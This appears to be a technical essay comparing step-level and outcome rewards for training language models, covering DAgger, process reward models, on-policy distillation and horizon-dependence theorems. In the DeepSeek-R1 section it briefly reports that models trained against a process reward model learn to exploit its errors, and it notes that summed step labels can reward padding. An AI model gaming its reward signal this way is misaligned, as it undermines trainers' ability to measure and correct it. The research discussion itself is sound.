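| The learner, one attempt | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Best of 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Setlur and colleagues prove more generally that, for an idealised update, the learner's guaranteed improvement grows with the variance of the prover's advantages across the learner's possible steps, and shrinks if the prover and learner rank those steps in opposite orders. In their search experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, best of 4 was a better prover than best of 2 or best of 32.

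The team then trained Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Test accuracy was more than 7 points higher with prover rewards than with outcome rewards alone (more than 6, according to the abstract), and training needed roughly a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. Earlier automatic PRMs had improved on outcome rewards by only 1 or 2 points.

These results for step-level reward are strong, but they fit the analogy with DAgger less well than they first appear to. For both learners, the best prover was the 2-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning, and they overtook it within a few updates. The lemma would guarantee only that a learner with good scores does about as well as that prover, but the learners did much better. Setlur and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to exploration. An outcome reward penalizes every step of a failed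 attempt, while scoring steps with the prover still rewards the useful ones, so the learner keeps trying them.

### AgentPRM and rewards learned from demonstrations

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) is closer to the imitation-learning tradition. Its method, AgentPRM, trains a model for tasks with many turns and, like DAgger, repeatedly collects data from the learner's own runs. The current policy attempts the task many times, and a process reward model (PRM) learns to predict, for each action, the average final reward of the runs that passed through it. The policy then learns to choose actions that the PRM scores highly while staying close to its previous version, which generated the PRM's training data.

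Choudhury tested the loop on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. A model with 3 billion parameters succeeded on 64.9% of tasks after supervised fine-tuning, and on 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1% after one, two and three rounds of the loop. Choudhury compared these results with the starting policy and with larger models that were only prompted, so the comparisons do not separate the benefit of step scores from that of reinforcement learning in general.

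This basic version scores actions by the learner's own prospects and has no expert. Choudhury adds one by changing the target to

(1−α) Qᵖ(s, a) + α Aᵘ(s, a)

where μ is now a reference policy. Setting α to 1 gives AggreVaTe. With α at 0.5 and a reference policy that succeeded 65% of the time, the learner reached 82%. Without the reference, and with the same 10,000 runs of its own, training was unstable and success fell from 64% to 32% before recovering. The reference policy's values came from 70,000 runs, so the extra data may account for some of the stability.

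A variant called InversePRM tests more directly whether scores can replace an expert's labels. It uses 10,000 expert demonstrations and no outcome reward. The PRM learns to tell the expert's moves from the learner's, and the learner trains on the resulting scores in its own runs. Supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations gave 63.4% success, while two rounds of InversePRM gave 86.6%, close to the expert's 91.0%. Choudhury attributes the gap to the fine-tuned model's trouble recovering once it left the expert's path. The result matches what this view predicts, though InversePRM also had the benefit of practising in the game.

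A similar method gave mixed results on single-turn reasoning. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared learned rewards with supervised fine-tuning on three models and three datasets. The best version of the reward beat fine-tuning in 7 of the 9 combinations, but the best version was usually the one that scored only the end of the trace. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B reached 70.1% accuracy with fine-tuning, 85.8% with a score at the end and 38.4% with a score on every token. This shows that dense scores can be hard to learn from. The experiment does not test whether blaming a particular step helps, because all versions averaged their scores over the trace and gave every token the same credit.

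### Whose states, whose actions, what weight

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, put most of these methods into one formula. Each method draws a state s from somewhere, takes an action a in that state from somewhere, and adjusts the policy π to increase the average of

w(s, a) · log π(a | s)

A positive weight w makes the action more likely and a negative weight makes it less likely. The table follows their scheme and adds rows for AggreVaTe and prover rewards.

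| Method | Whose states | Whose actions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Expert's | Expert's | 1 |
| DAgger | Learner's, with some expert control early on | Expert's | 1 |
| AggreVaTe | Learner's | Any action the learner tries | Expert's advantage for the action |
| Outcome reward | Learner's | Learner's | One score for the whole trace |
| Prover reward | Learner's | Learner's | Learner's value plus prover's advantage |
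| On-policy distillation | Learner's | Learner's | Teacher's log-probability minus learner's |

Every method except behaviour cloning, including outcome reward, trains on the learner's states. If distribution shift were the whole problem, all of them would solve it. They differ in how much information they give the learner about each state. In DAgger, that information comes from the expert's choice of action, since the weight in the table is always 1.

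### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own traces and a stronger teacher model scores every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* names DAgger as an inspiration and process reward modelling as a similar method. It compares outcome-based training to playing chess without a coach, ordinary distillation to watching a grandmaster play from positions a novice will never reach, and on-policy distillation to having a coach grade each of the novice's own moves.

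The student first samples a trace in the usual way. The teacher then reads the trace once and computes the probability that it would have given to each token. The advantage of a token is

log π_teacher(token | text so far) − log π_student(token | text so far)

and an ordinary reinforcement-learning update does the rest. On average, the update reduces the reverse KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's choices are from the teacher's in the student's own states. It is zero when the two models behave identically. Thinking Machines Lab considers only the next token at each point and ignores effects on later ones, which did no harm in its experiments.

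In the pencil problem, suppose the student gives "114" a probability of 20% at line 3 and the teacher gives it 0.1%. The token's score is log(0.001/0.2), or about −5.3. At line 4, both models give 28.5 a high probability after "114 ÷ 4 =", so it scores close to zero. Thinking Machines Lab found the same pattern in a real trace, where the teacher penalised the tokens that began a wrong line of thought but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable by then. Continuing with "114 ÷ 4" also gets a low score if the teacher would have stopped after line 3 to correct the sum.

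The teacher's log-probability can serve as an estimate of the advantage in the lemma. Suppose the teacher chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Qᴱ(s, a)/τ), where the temperature τ controls how often it picks inferior ones. Taking logarithms gives

τ log π_teacher(a | s) = Qᴱ(s, a) − c(s)

where c(s) is the same for every action in the state. Ranking actions by the teacher's log-probability is then the same as ranking them by the expert's advantage. *CAST* uses this relation in the other direction, to show that training on its solver's scores amounts to on-policy distillation from a teacher that has no token probabilities to offer.

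The assumption suits a puzzle solver better than a language model, whose probabilities also reflect its habits of wording. If the teacher writes "so" 99% of the time and "hence" 1% of the time, a student that writes "hence" may receive a heavy penalty even though the choice has zero advantage. Viano and colleagues think the main attraction of learning from values is that the learner needs to know only which actions are good, not which of several good actions the expert prefers.

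### A correction and a grade

DAgger's expert supplies the better step, but a learner that receives only grades has to come across it by itself.

Suppose the model has just written 94 + 30 = 114. The best next line is "Wait, 94 + 30 is 124", and the model has a 1% chance of writing it. In DAgger, the expert supplies that line the first time the model reaches this state. With a perfect step-level reward, the model must sample the line before it can be rewarded for it, which takes 100 attempts on average. There is an 85% chance that 16 attempts from this state will all miss the line, and a 53% chance that 64 will. It takes 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of sampling it at least once.

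The size of the update differs by the same factor. In a simple case, the policy has one adjustable score for each possible line and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. If the right line has probability p, training on the expert's label raises its score at a rate of 1 − p, which is 0.99 here. Training on a reward of 1 for the right line and 0 for any other raises it at an average rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.0099. The reward is nearly as informative as the label only when the policy already writes the right line most of the time.

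Low grades help too, but they work much better against one dominant mistake than against many unlikely ones. Suppose the model writes "114 ÷ 4 = 28.5" 90% of the time and the correction 1% of the time. If training eliminates the wrong line and the other lines share its probability in proportion, the correction rises to 10%. If there are instead 99 different wrong lines with a probability of 1% each, eliminating one of them raises the correction only to about 1.01%.

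Even so, a grade for each step is far better than a grade at the end when a solution needs several unlikely steps. Suppose it needs two, and the model has a 1% chance of producing each. With only an outcome reward, the model succeeds once in 10,000 runs. With accurate step scores, it can find and learn the steps in about 100 attempts each, while an expert could provide both with two labels. The saving depends on the earlier step being scored as progress. If the score comes from eight of the model's own continuations, each with a 1% chance of success, there is a 92% chance that all eight fail and the good step scores zero. If a somewhat stronger prover wrote the continuations, the step would score above zero more often.

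Trainers can also use search to turn grades into corrections. In *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rewrite programs after seeing test results. A learned verifier scores all the programs the model has written for a problem. The best one becomes the label for every state reached on that problem, including those that follow failed attempts, and the model trains on these labels as in DAgger. Using the lemma, they prove a bound linear in H. Their condition, that a single action can change the expected reward by at most 1, holds for any task with one final grade of 0 or 1. The method relies on a more specific property of the setting, that the model can replace a bad program with a complete new one at any turn.

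Search still cannot select a step that the model never writes. Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 candidates for each line. A line that the model had a 1% chance of writing would appear among them about 62% of the time, and one with a 0.01% chance would appear about 1% of the time.

Other remedies change what the learner tries. In the first round of AgentPRM, Choudhury started half the training examples from states an expert had visited, and peak success rose from 73.9% to 82%. Adding an instruction to explore different strategies raised it to 84%. Both figures came from the same PRM and starting policy, so the PRM's scores could already support a better policy than the learner had first found with them.

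On-policy distillation has this limitation even though its teacher could write the correction, because it usually scores only the tokens that the student sampled. Suppose the teacher would start a correction 90% of the time and the student 1% of the time. In the softmax model with just these two options, reducing the reverse KL raises the score for the correction at an average rate of about 0.07. Training directly on the teacher's choices in the same state, as DAgger does, raises it at 0.89. Thinking Machines Lab notes that reverse-KL methods work within what the student can already produce. The lab generally applies them after supervised fine-tuning has made the teacher's kind of reasoning reasonably likely.

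A weak student also spends its early training in states from which it can learn little. Li and colleagues trained software agents with on-policy distillation and with a form of DAgger in which the teacher sometimes takes a turn. After about 3,000 training samples, the DAgger agent solved 20% of 100 programming tasks and the distilled agent solved 13%. The teacher's turns changed which states the agent visited as well as the labels, so we can't attribute the lead to corrections alone.

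The advantage of grades is that the learner can do better than whoever supplies them. A learner that copies corrections perfectly only becomes as good as the expert. Choudhury's learner succeeded 82% of the time with help from a reference policy that succeeded 65% of the time, because half of the learner's target still came from the reward for finishing the task.

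## The view that rewarding the final answer is enough

Two arguments support rewarding only the final answer. First, the model trains on its own traces, including its mistakes, so it encounters the states that behaviour cloning leaves out. Second, perfect step scores would add up to the final reward minus a constant, so using them would not change which policy is best. The main doubt is how many traces the model needs to learn anything about its early steps from a reward given only at the end.

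### Learning to recover without step labels

Outcome-reward training on mathematics or code needs only a program to check answers. In a common version, the model writes a group of solutions to one problem, the program gives each a 1 or a 0, and the trainer subtracts the group's average from each reward. Training then makes every token in the solutions with a positive result more likely, and every token in the others less likely.

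Suppose the model writes 94 + 30 = 114 in 10% of its solutions to the pencil problem. It reaches 24 in 90% of the solutions without this mistake and in 10% of those with it, for an overall success rate of 82%. Solutions with the mistake then score 0.10 − 0.82 = −0.72 on average, and the others score +0.08, so training makes the mistake rarer even though nobody has marked line 3. Among the solutions with the mistake, those that correct it score +0.18 and the rest score −0.82, so training also makes the model more likely to correct itself after the mistake.

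Outcome-reward training avoids the mismatch behind behaviour cloning's εH² bound because its objective is to maximise the model's own success rate. If it found the best available policy, step scores would have no distribution shift left to correct.

Rewarding only the final answer gives a noisy signal about each step. If a solution contains the mistaken line 114, then corrects it and reaches the right answer, rewarding that solution makes both the mistake and the correction more likely. The trainer can distinguish the bad line from the good one only by averaging over many solutions. When a step changes the chance of success from 90% to 10%, a handful of solutions is enough. When a step raises it from 50% to 51%, the trainer needs about 20,000 solutions with the step and 20,000 without it before the difference is twice its standard error. An accurate step score would show the difference in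 a single solution.

### What perfect step scores would change

The cancellation that proves the performance difference lemma for text works for any fixed policy μ. For any solution to problem x with final reward R,

Aᵘ(s₁, a₁) + … + Aᵘ(s_H, a_H) = R − Vᵘ(x)

Vᵘ(x) is the same for every solution to the problem, so the summed scores rank solutions exactly as the final reward does. Jia and colleagues use the lemma to extend the result to tasks where chance affects the next state. Whether μ is good or bad, the policy with the highest expected total of μ's advantages also has the highest expected reward.

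The speed of learning can still change. Reinforcement learning often credits a line with the sum of all the scores from that line onwards, which here equals R − Vᵘ(sₕ), the final reward minus a baseline. The expert from the previous section had a 95% chance of success until line 3 of the spoiled solution, then 40%, 10% and zero, so the credits for the five lines are −0.95, −0.95, −0.95, −0.40 and −0.10. Lines 1 and 2 are still penalized as much as line 3, and only averaging over other solutions corrects this.

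To blame only line 3, the trainer has to give each line its own advantage and ignore the advantages of later lines. This is safe with the learner's own advantages, because it only reduces noise in the update, but with a separate prover's advantages it can push the update in the wrong direction.

An example that Jia and colleagues use for another purpose shows how. A learner first chooses between two states, b and c, and gets no reward for that choice. In b, the better action earns 1 and the worse earns 0. In c, the better action earns 2/3 and the worse earns 1/2. The policy μ goes to b and would take the worse action in either state, so it earns 0.

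| Learner's choices | True reward | Sum of μ's advantages | Sum of μ's Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, better action | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| b, worse action | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| c, better action | 2/3 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 |
| c, worse action | 1/2 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 |

The summed advantages match the true reward in every row. But a learner that considered only the advantage of its first choice would choose c (1/2) over b (0), and could then earn at most 2/3.

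The paper uses the example to warn against using Q-values as step rewards. A Q-value is the expected reward after an action, so adding Q-values counts the same future success again at every step. In the table, this makes c look best, and the learner loses 1/3 of the reward it could have had. The warning matters in practice because *Math-Shepherd* labels each step with the share of continuations that reach the right answer, which is an estimate of a Q-value. If solutions can vary in length, summing such labels also rewards padding. Ten restatements of the problem, each leaving a 90% chance of success, would add 9 to the total.

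Rewarding the number of correct steps has a related fault. At 99% accuracy per step, a model gets 99 steps of a 100-step solution right on average, so its training would seem nearly finished even though most of its solutions contain a mistake. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, suggests starting with the count, which is easier to learn from, and gradually moving to a reward that requires every step to be correct.

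### Recovering step rewards from totals

The main theorem of Jia and colleagues asks whether data with a reward for every step contain much that data with only totals lack. A fixed policy, π_off, has produced n runs. The learner sees the states and actions of each run and its total reward R, which lies between 0 and 1. It also has a set 𝓡 of candidate reward functions, one of which is the true one. It chooses the candidate r̂ whose totals fit the data best:

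r̂ = the r in 𝓡 that minimises Σ (r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R)², summed over the n runs

Let J_r̂(π) be the total that policy π would be expected to earn if r̂ were the true reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies

|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≤ constant × H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|𝓡|/δ) / n)

The coverage coefficient C compares π with π_off, the policy that produced the data. For each step, state and action, we divide the probability that π reaches that state and takes that action by the same probability for π_off. C is the largest of these ratios. If π makes some move in 10% of its runs and π_off makes it in 1%, C is at least 10. If π makes a move that π_off never makes, C is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing.

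To train a policy, the learner fits r̂ on half of the runs, uses it to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half, and gives the result to any algorithm that expects step rewards. The guarantee for this simple version requires data that cover every policy the algorithm might choose. A more cautious version scores each policy under the model of the task that fits the data but gives that policy the lowest value, and it requires coverage of only the best policy. Even learners that see every step reward need a number of runs proportional to C in the worst case, so the dependence on C is no worse for learners that see only totals.

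C compares single moves rather than whole runs, which is surprising because errors in r̂ could cancel within the recorded runs and reappear when a new policy combines the same moves differently. Suppose r̂ is 0.3 too high for one move in step 1 and 0.3 too low for one move in step 2. The totals are right only if the two moves always occur together. If many different beginnings lead to the same state, an error after that state cannot cancel all the different errors before it, so r̂ will not match some of the recorded totals. The proof turns this into a bound showing that, at any state that appears often in the data, the errors before it and after it must each be nearly constant. A new policy that mostly visits such states therefore cannot accumulate a large error.

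The paper has a similar guarantee for scores fitted to a policy's advantages. If the scores have mean squared error ε on the data, a learner that maximises their sum falls short of the best policy by at most 2H√(Cε), plus whatever it loses by not maximising the sum perfectly. Here C has to cover all policies. Jia and colleagues conclude that any benefit of step rewards in experiments probably comes from "algorithmic limitations rather than inherent statistical difficulties".

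### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without a PRM

The best-known practical case for outcome rewards is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Its developers trained its reasoning mainly with rule-based checks of final answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists process reward models (PRMs) among the developers' unsuccessful attempts, partly because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Finally, a model trained against a PRM learns to exploit the PRM's errors, so the developers have to keep retraining the PRM, which takes compute and complicates the process. They still found PRMs useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding search. Moonshot AI's *Kimi k1.5*, from the same month, also reported strong results without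 a PRM.

All three reasons concern the cost and quality of step scores, so accurate scores could still be useful. The theory of Jia and colleagues also allows for this, because it doesn't rule out faster learning.

DeepSeek later moved partway back toward step-level reward. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025) notes that a correct answer does not guarantee correct reasoning, and that proofs often have no final number to check. DeepSeek trained a verifier to look for errors in a proof and grade its rigour, then used the grade as a reward. The verifier reads the steps but gives the whole proof a single grade, so this reward falls between step-level and final-answer reward.

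### How much "polynomial factors" can hide

Jia and colleagues prove the equivalence only "up to polynomial factors" in H, and DAgger's entire improvement on behaviour cloning, from H² to H, was one such factor.

Squaring the bound shows that the number of runs it requires for a fixed error grows with H³. Ignoring the constant, if C and the logarithm are both 10, an error of 0.1 requires about 10 million runs at H = 10 and 10 billion at H = 100. When the total reward can grow with H, the paper's best bound for learning from totals requires H³ times as many runs as an existing bound for learning from step rewards, which is a factor of a million at H = 100. Both are upper bounds, so the true gap may be much smaller, and the paper does not determine its size.

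*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) measures a gap of this kind exactly, in a simpler setting. An unknown rule maps any text to its next token, and applying the rule H times to a question produces an answer. The learner sees questions paired with either the final answer alone or the full chain of tokens, and must predict the answers to new questions. The number of examples it needs does not depend on H when it sees full chains, but can grow as fast as linearly in H when it sees only answers. Essentially every growth rate between constant and linear occurs for some class of rules. In the worst classes, a learner that sees only answers needs about 100 times as many examples for a 100-step task as for a one-step task.

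The result assumes that the rule is deterministic and belongs to the learner's class, and that the class has finite VC dimension. (The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a rule for every possible pattern of yes-or-no outputs.) It also concerns learning from demonstrations, not from grades, and the learner that sees only answers never makes attempts of its own. Hanneke and colleagues therefore show that steps can carry much information that answers lack, but not that rewarding each step would provide it.

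According to a theorem in *The Deterministic Horizon*, learning from final answers takes about H/ln H times as many examples as learning from step labels, where H is the number of steps. That is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100. The learner is a verifier that judges whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer, so the theorem does not cover training a policy. The theorem also assumes that models in the class can reach the same distribution of answers through different intermediate steps. The argument uses H models, each with one unusually error-prone step in a different place and slightly fewer errors elsewhere, so that all of them succeed equally often. Final answers alone therefore give little information about which step is the error-prone one.

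The thesis points out that this would be consistent with the theorem of Jia and colleagues, since H/ln H is a polynomial-sized factor. But the proof printed in the thesis does not establish the ratio. With N examples, its upper bound on the error from step labels is proportional to H·ln(N/H)/N, and its lower bound on the error from answers is proportional to H·ln N/N. H cancels when the second bound is divided by the first, which leaves a ratio of only about 1.5 for 20 steps and 10,000 examples.

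The experiment in *The Deterministic Horizon* is better evidence. On the competition problems in MATH, a verifier needed 4.8 times as many examples with outcome labels as with step labels to reach 15% error. The formula predicts a ratio of 5.4 for the average chain length of 14.3 steps, or about 4.1 after adjusting for wrong labels. One ratio at one average length is not enough to confirm how the gap grows with H, but a nearly fivefold saving in examples would matter to anyone paying for labels.

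### Coverage when the state is the whole text

The coefficient C raises a more serious problem than the powers of H. The theorem's strength comes from tasks where many histories lead to the same state. In text, the state is everything written so far, so no two histories lead to the same state. The last state contains the whole trace, so covering that state means covering the trace. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons between pairs of answers. They write that for language models that work token by token, their coefficient essentially becomes the coefficient for whole traces.

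That coefficient can grow exponentially with the number of lines. Suppose the best policy always writes one particular solution of H lines, and the policy that produced the data writes each correct line with probability p. The whole solution appears in the data with probability p^H, so C is 1/p^H. If p is 50% and the solution has 20 lines, C is about a million. If the state recorded only the current line number, C would be 2.

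| Chance of each correct line | C for 5 lines | C for 100 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32 | about 10³⁰ |
| 90% | 1.7 | about 38,000 |
| 99% | 1.05 | 2.7 |

The last row may explain some of the success of outcome rewards in practice. A model that already gets nearly every step right needs little data even to cover whole traces. The table exaggerates the difficulty, because real problems have many correct solutions and the data need to cover only some of them.

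The theorem also assumes a fixed set of recorded runs, and Jia and colleagues leave training on fresh data to future work. DeepSeek-R1 and similar models are trained on new traces collected after every update. If p rises from 50% to 60%, the next batch comes from the better policy, so no single batch has to cover the final policy. Whether p rises depends on whether the final answers provide enough information about individual steps, and the theorem does not address that for fresh data.

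### When later steps hide an early mistake

A final answer provides little information about an early step if later steps weaken that step's effect. Suppose a solution is either on track or off track, and each later step has a 5% chance of switching it to the other state. After 20 steps, a solution that started on track has a 56% chance of being on track, compared with 44% for one that started off track. After 100 steps, the two chances differ by about 0.003 percentage points.

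Emadi turns this into a general bound. Let Δ² measure how differently a good and a bad version of step h leave the state straight afterwards, using the chi-squared divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Let η be the largest fraction of that difference that can survive one later step. In the example with two states, η is (1 − 2 × 0.05)² = 0.81. At most Δ²·η^(H−h) remains when the answer arrives, so telling the two versions apart from answers alone takes roughly

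n ≥ 1 / (Δ² · η^(H−h))

traces, up to a constant that depends on how certain the test has to be. Solving for the distance gives a critical horizon of ln(nΔ²)/ln(1/η) steps. With a million traces, Δ² = 0.1 and η = 0.9, it is about 110 steps. If η is 0.7, it falls to 32. More data extends it slowly: at η = 0.9, doubling the number of traces adds fewer than 7 steps.

This result does not contradict the theorem of Jia and colleagues because, according to Emadi, it applies when C grows exponentially with H. It also suggests a compromise between scoring every step and scoring only the final answer. A trustworthy score partway through restarts the decay, so a trainer could place scores at regular intervals shorter than the critical horizon. The number of scores would still have to grow almost in proportion to H.

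The bound depends on three assumptions. First, the meaning of a partial solution, apart from its wording, must contain everything that affects the meaning of the next step. Second, every later step must reduce the difference, so that η is below 1. Third, the test of an early step must use only final answers, although a model in training has access to the whole text. With that text, a learner could use the answers to learn which late states tend to succeed, then which earlier states tend to lead to those, and continue backwards. This is easier if the same states recur often, so it depends partly on coverage.

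A defender of outcome rewards can also reply that if final answers hardly depend on an early step, getting it wrong hardly reduces the success rate. Under Emadi's assumptions, the choice between the two versions of the step can change the chance of a right answer by at most ½√(Δ²·η^(H−h)). At a distance of 110 steps, with the same Δ² and η as before, that is 0.05 percentage points. All the earlier steps together could change the chance by less than 1 percentage point, if each has the same Δ². Ignoring these steps therefore has little effect on how often the model is right, though it may do a lot of harm if the trainer wants sound reasoning.

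This reply is convincing only while the later steps don't change. As a model becomes more reliable, its later steps obscure the effect of earlier ones less, so the critical horizon lengthens and early steps matter more. With η at 0.99, a million traces can reveal the effect of a step about 1,150 steps before the final answer. The difficult case is a step that makes no visible difference to the current model's results but is necessary for the best model.

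### When a correct step does not yet pay

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, study such cases. They treat a model as a chooser among fixed skills. At each of H steps it picks one, and the skill determines the next token. A checker passes or fails the result, and the trainer reinforces only the traces that pass. Whether training makes a skill more likely at a given step depends on one ratio:

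ρ = (chance of passing if the model picks the skill there) / (chance of passing if it does not)

The average update is proportional to 1 − 1/ρ, so training favours the skill when ρ is above 1 and suppresses it when ρ is below 1, whether or not the skill is correct in any other sense.

Suppose that at every step the correct skill has a ratio of at least 1 + α and every other skill has a ratio below 1. This must hold for the starting model and for any model at least as likely to pick the correct skill at each step. Barzilai and colleagues then prove that training reaches a failure rate of at most ε after a number of updates proportional to

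(1 + 1/α) · H² · log(H/m) / m²

where m is the smaller of ε and the starting model's lowest probability for a correct skill. Growth in H² is modest compared with the exponential costs above.

The condition holds in tasks where partly correct work helps. In their example, each wrong step multiplies the chance of passing by λ, which acts as the chance of recovering from that step. The factor 1 + 1/α is then at most 1/(1 − λ), which is 2 when the model recovers half the time and 10 when it recovers 90% of the time. They think most reasoning problems behave this way for language models.

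However, the bound is on the number of updates, and the trainer may have to generate many failed traces before one passes. If the starting model picks the correct skill half the time and λ is one half, a 50-step trace passes with probability 0.75⁵⁰, or about once in 1.8 million attempts. If it picks the correct skill 95% of the time, 28% of its traces pass. Step scores would help most in the first case, because the model could learn from traces that fail.

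Parity problems give no partial credit. The model reads a string of d bits, each +1 or −1, and must output the product of a hidden subset of them. At each step it chooses whether to include the next bit. The answer is right exactly half the time whether the model makes one wrong choice or ten, so a correct choice helps only when all the others are correct. For a model that starts by choosing at random, α is 1/2^(d−1). With 20 bits, a correct choice raises the chance of passing from 50% to about 50.0001%. A score on each choice would reveal the subset almost immediately. Barzilai and colleagues doubt that ordinary reasoning problems are this extreme.

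In their last example, training on the final reward alone can lead the model to a worse answer. The prompt is 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits, each a 1 or a 2. Writing 1 twice always passes, writing 2 twice passes only if the prompt was 1, and mixed answers always fail. Suppose the model writes 1 with probability p at each step. If its first digit is 1, it passes with probability p. If its first digit is 2, it passes with probability (1 − p)/2. So 1, the correct first digit, is more likely to pass only if p is above 1/3. With very large batches, a model that starts above 1/3 reaches a success rate of 100%, while one that starts below 1/3 learns to write 2 twice and stays at 50%.

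Practice on the model's own traces does not cure this form of compounding error. The model is bad at the second step, so the correct first step looks like a mistake. At p = 20%, the model succeeds 20% of the time after a correct first digit and 40% of the time after a wrong one. Its own advantages therefore favor the wrong digit, however precisely they are measured. For a prover that wrote 1 with probability 60%, the success rate would be 60% after the correct digit and 20% after the wrong one. Adding the prover's advantages to the model's own values with equal weight would make the correct digit the better choice.

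The trap exists only because the model in the example cannot use the prompt or its first digit to choose its second digit. A language model can use both, so it could learn from the passing traces to follow a 1 with another 1. Once it did so reliably, starting with 1 would increase its reward.

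## The view that error accumulation is not what holds imitation back

The quadratic bound for behaviour cloning starts from an error rate per step and limits the harm it can do. Foster and colleagues start from the number of recorded solutions, n, and ask how far a model trained on them can fall short of the expert. For cloning with the logarithmic loss, the standard way to train language models, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

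J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here R is the maximum total reward for a trace and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The horizon H does not appear. Suppose the learner has a million candidate policies and 10,000 recorded solutions, and only the final answer counts, so R is 1. With 95% confidence, the learner's success rate is within 1.4 percentage points of the expert's, whether the solutions have 5 lines or 5,000.

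### Counting disagreements by the trace

The proof treats each trace as a single unit. It defines ρ as the probability that the learner and the expert would disagree at least once in a trace, so a trace with four disagreements counts the same as a trace with one.

ρ is the same whether the expert or the learner controls the run, because in a run without disagreement both would write the same lines, which makes such a run equally likely either way. DAgger's queries to the expert are therefore unnecessary. Recordings of the expert's states alone are enough to estimate how often the learner will leave those states when it works alone. Once it leaves them, it can lose at most R in reward, so the learner falls short of the expert by at most Rρ.

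The remaining step is to show that training makes ρ small. In the simplest case, every candidate policy always takes the same action in the same state, and the learner picks one that matches all the recordings. A policy that disagrees with the expert in a fraction ρ of runs will match n recorded runs with probability (1−ρ)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−ρn). The chance that any policy this bad matches them all is therefore at most |Π|e^(−ρn). Setting that equal to δ gives

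ρ = log(|Π|/δ) / n

One disagreement anywhere in a recording is enough to rule a policy out, so H never enters the calculation.

Language models give probabilities instead of fixed actions, and the logarithmic loss extends the argument to them. The sum of log π over the lines of a solution is the log probability of the whole solution, so cloning picks the policy that makes the recorded solutions most likely. The squared Hellinger distance measures how much two distributions differ. A standard result on maximum likelihood bounds this distance between the learner's traces and the expert's by 2·log(|Π|/δ)/n. If the expert is deterministic, ρ is at most four times this squared distance. Multiplying by R gives the theorem, apart from a small change inside the logarithm.

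### What the theorem requires

The expert has to be realizable, meaning it is one of the candidate policies. The total reward also has to stay between 0 and R. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, R equals the horizon H and the bound grows linearly with H.

log|Π| must also not grow with H. It need not grow if the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does. If the learner chose a separate policy from a million options at each of 100 steps, log|Π| would be 100 times as large. The bound in the example above would then rise from 0.014 to 1.1, which exceeds the maximum reward of 1 and so guarantees nothing.

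The table compares this bound with the one Foster and colleagues derive for a version of DAgger, leaving out constants and minor logarithmic terms. Π₁ is the set of options for a single step.

| Learner | Cloning | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Same parameters at every step | R · log\|Π\| / n | μH · log\|Π\| / n |
| Separate policy for each step | RH · log\|Π₁\| / n | μH · log\|Π₁\| / n |

When each step can earn a reward of 1 and the expert can immediately recover from any mistake, R = H and μ = 1. In this case, DAgger's factor-of-H advantage appears only in the bottom row. The H² lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues also belongs in that row, because their learner may need a different policy at every step.

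The theorem gives a poor estimate of the error in a real language model. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so it would take about 900 billion recorded solutions to bring the bound down to 10 percentage points. The theorem is useful because it shows how the error depends on H when everything else is equal.

### Why the quadratic bound still stands

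Ross and Bagnell took the error rate per step, ε, as given, and a policy with that error rate can lose on the order of εH² in reward over H steps. Foster and colleagues show that training is unlikely to produce such a policy.

Two cloned policies for a 100-step task can each have an ε of 0.001 on the expert's states but distribute their mistakes differently. The "scattered" policy makes exactly one mistake in 10% of runs and none in the others. The "concentrated" policy makes a mistake at every step in 0.1% of runs and none in the others. If one mistake can ruin a run, the scattered policy loses up to 10% of the possible reward and the concentrated policy at most 0.1%. But the more harmful scattered policy is also much easier to rule out, because 50 recorded runs have a 99.5% chance of exposing it and only a 5% chance of exposing the concentrated one.

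The older calculation multiplied the highest ε that could remain after training on n recordings, which comes from concentrated mistakes, by the greatest harm that ε could do, which comes from scattered mistakes. Combining these two worst cases made the result too high by a factor of H.

Dependence on the horizon returns if training leaves a fixed error at every step. Suppose a model's average loss per token, measured on a deterministic expert's solutions, is 0.0001 higher than the expert's own. The excess adds up over a trace of H tokens, and the same proof limits the shortfall to 4 × 0.0001 × H. This limit is 4 percentage points for 100 tokens and 40 for 1,000. The same happens if no policy in the class can get the error per step below some minimum. "No dependence on the horizon" therefore describes how many solutions the learner needs, not how a given loss per token affects a long answer.

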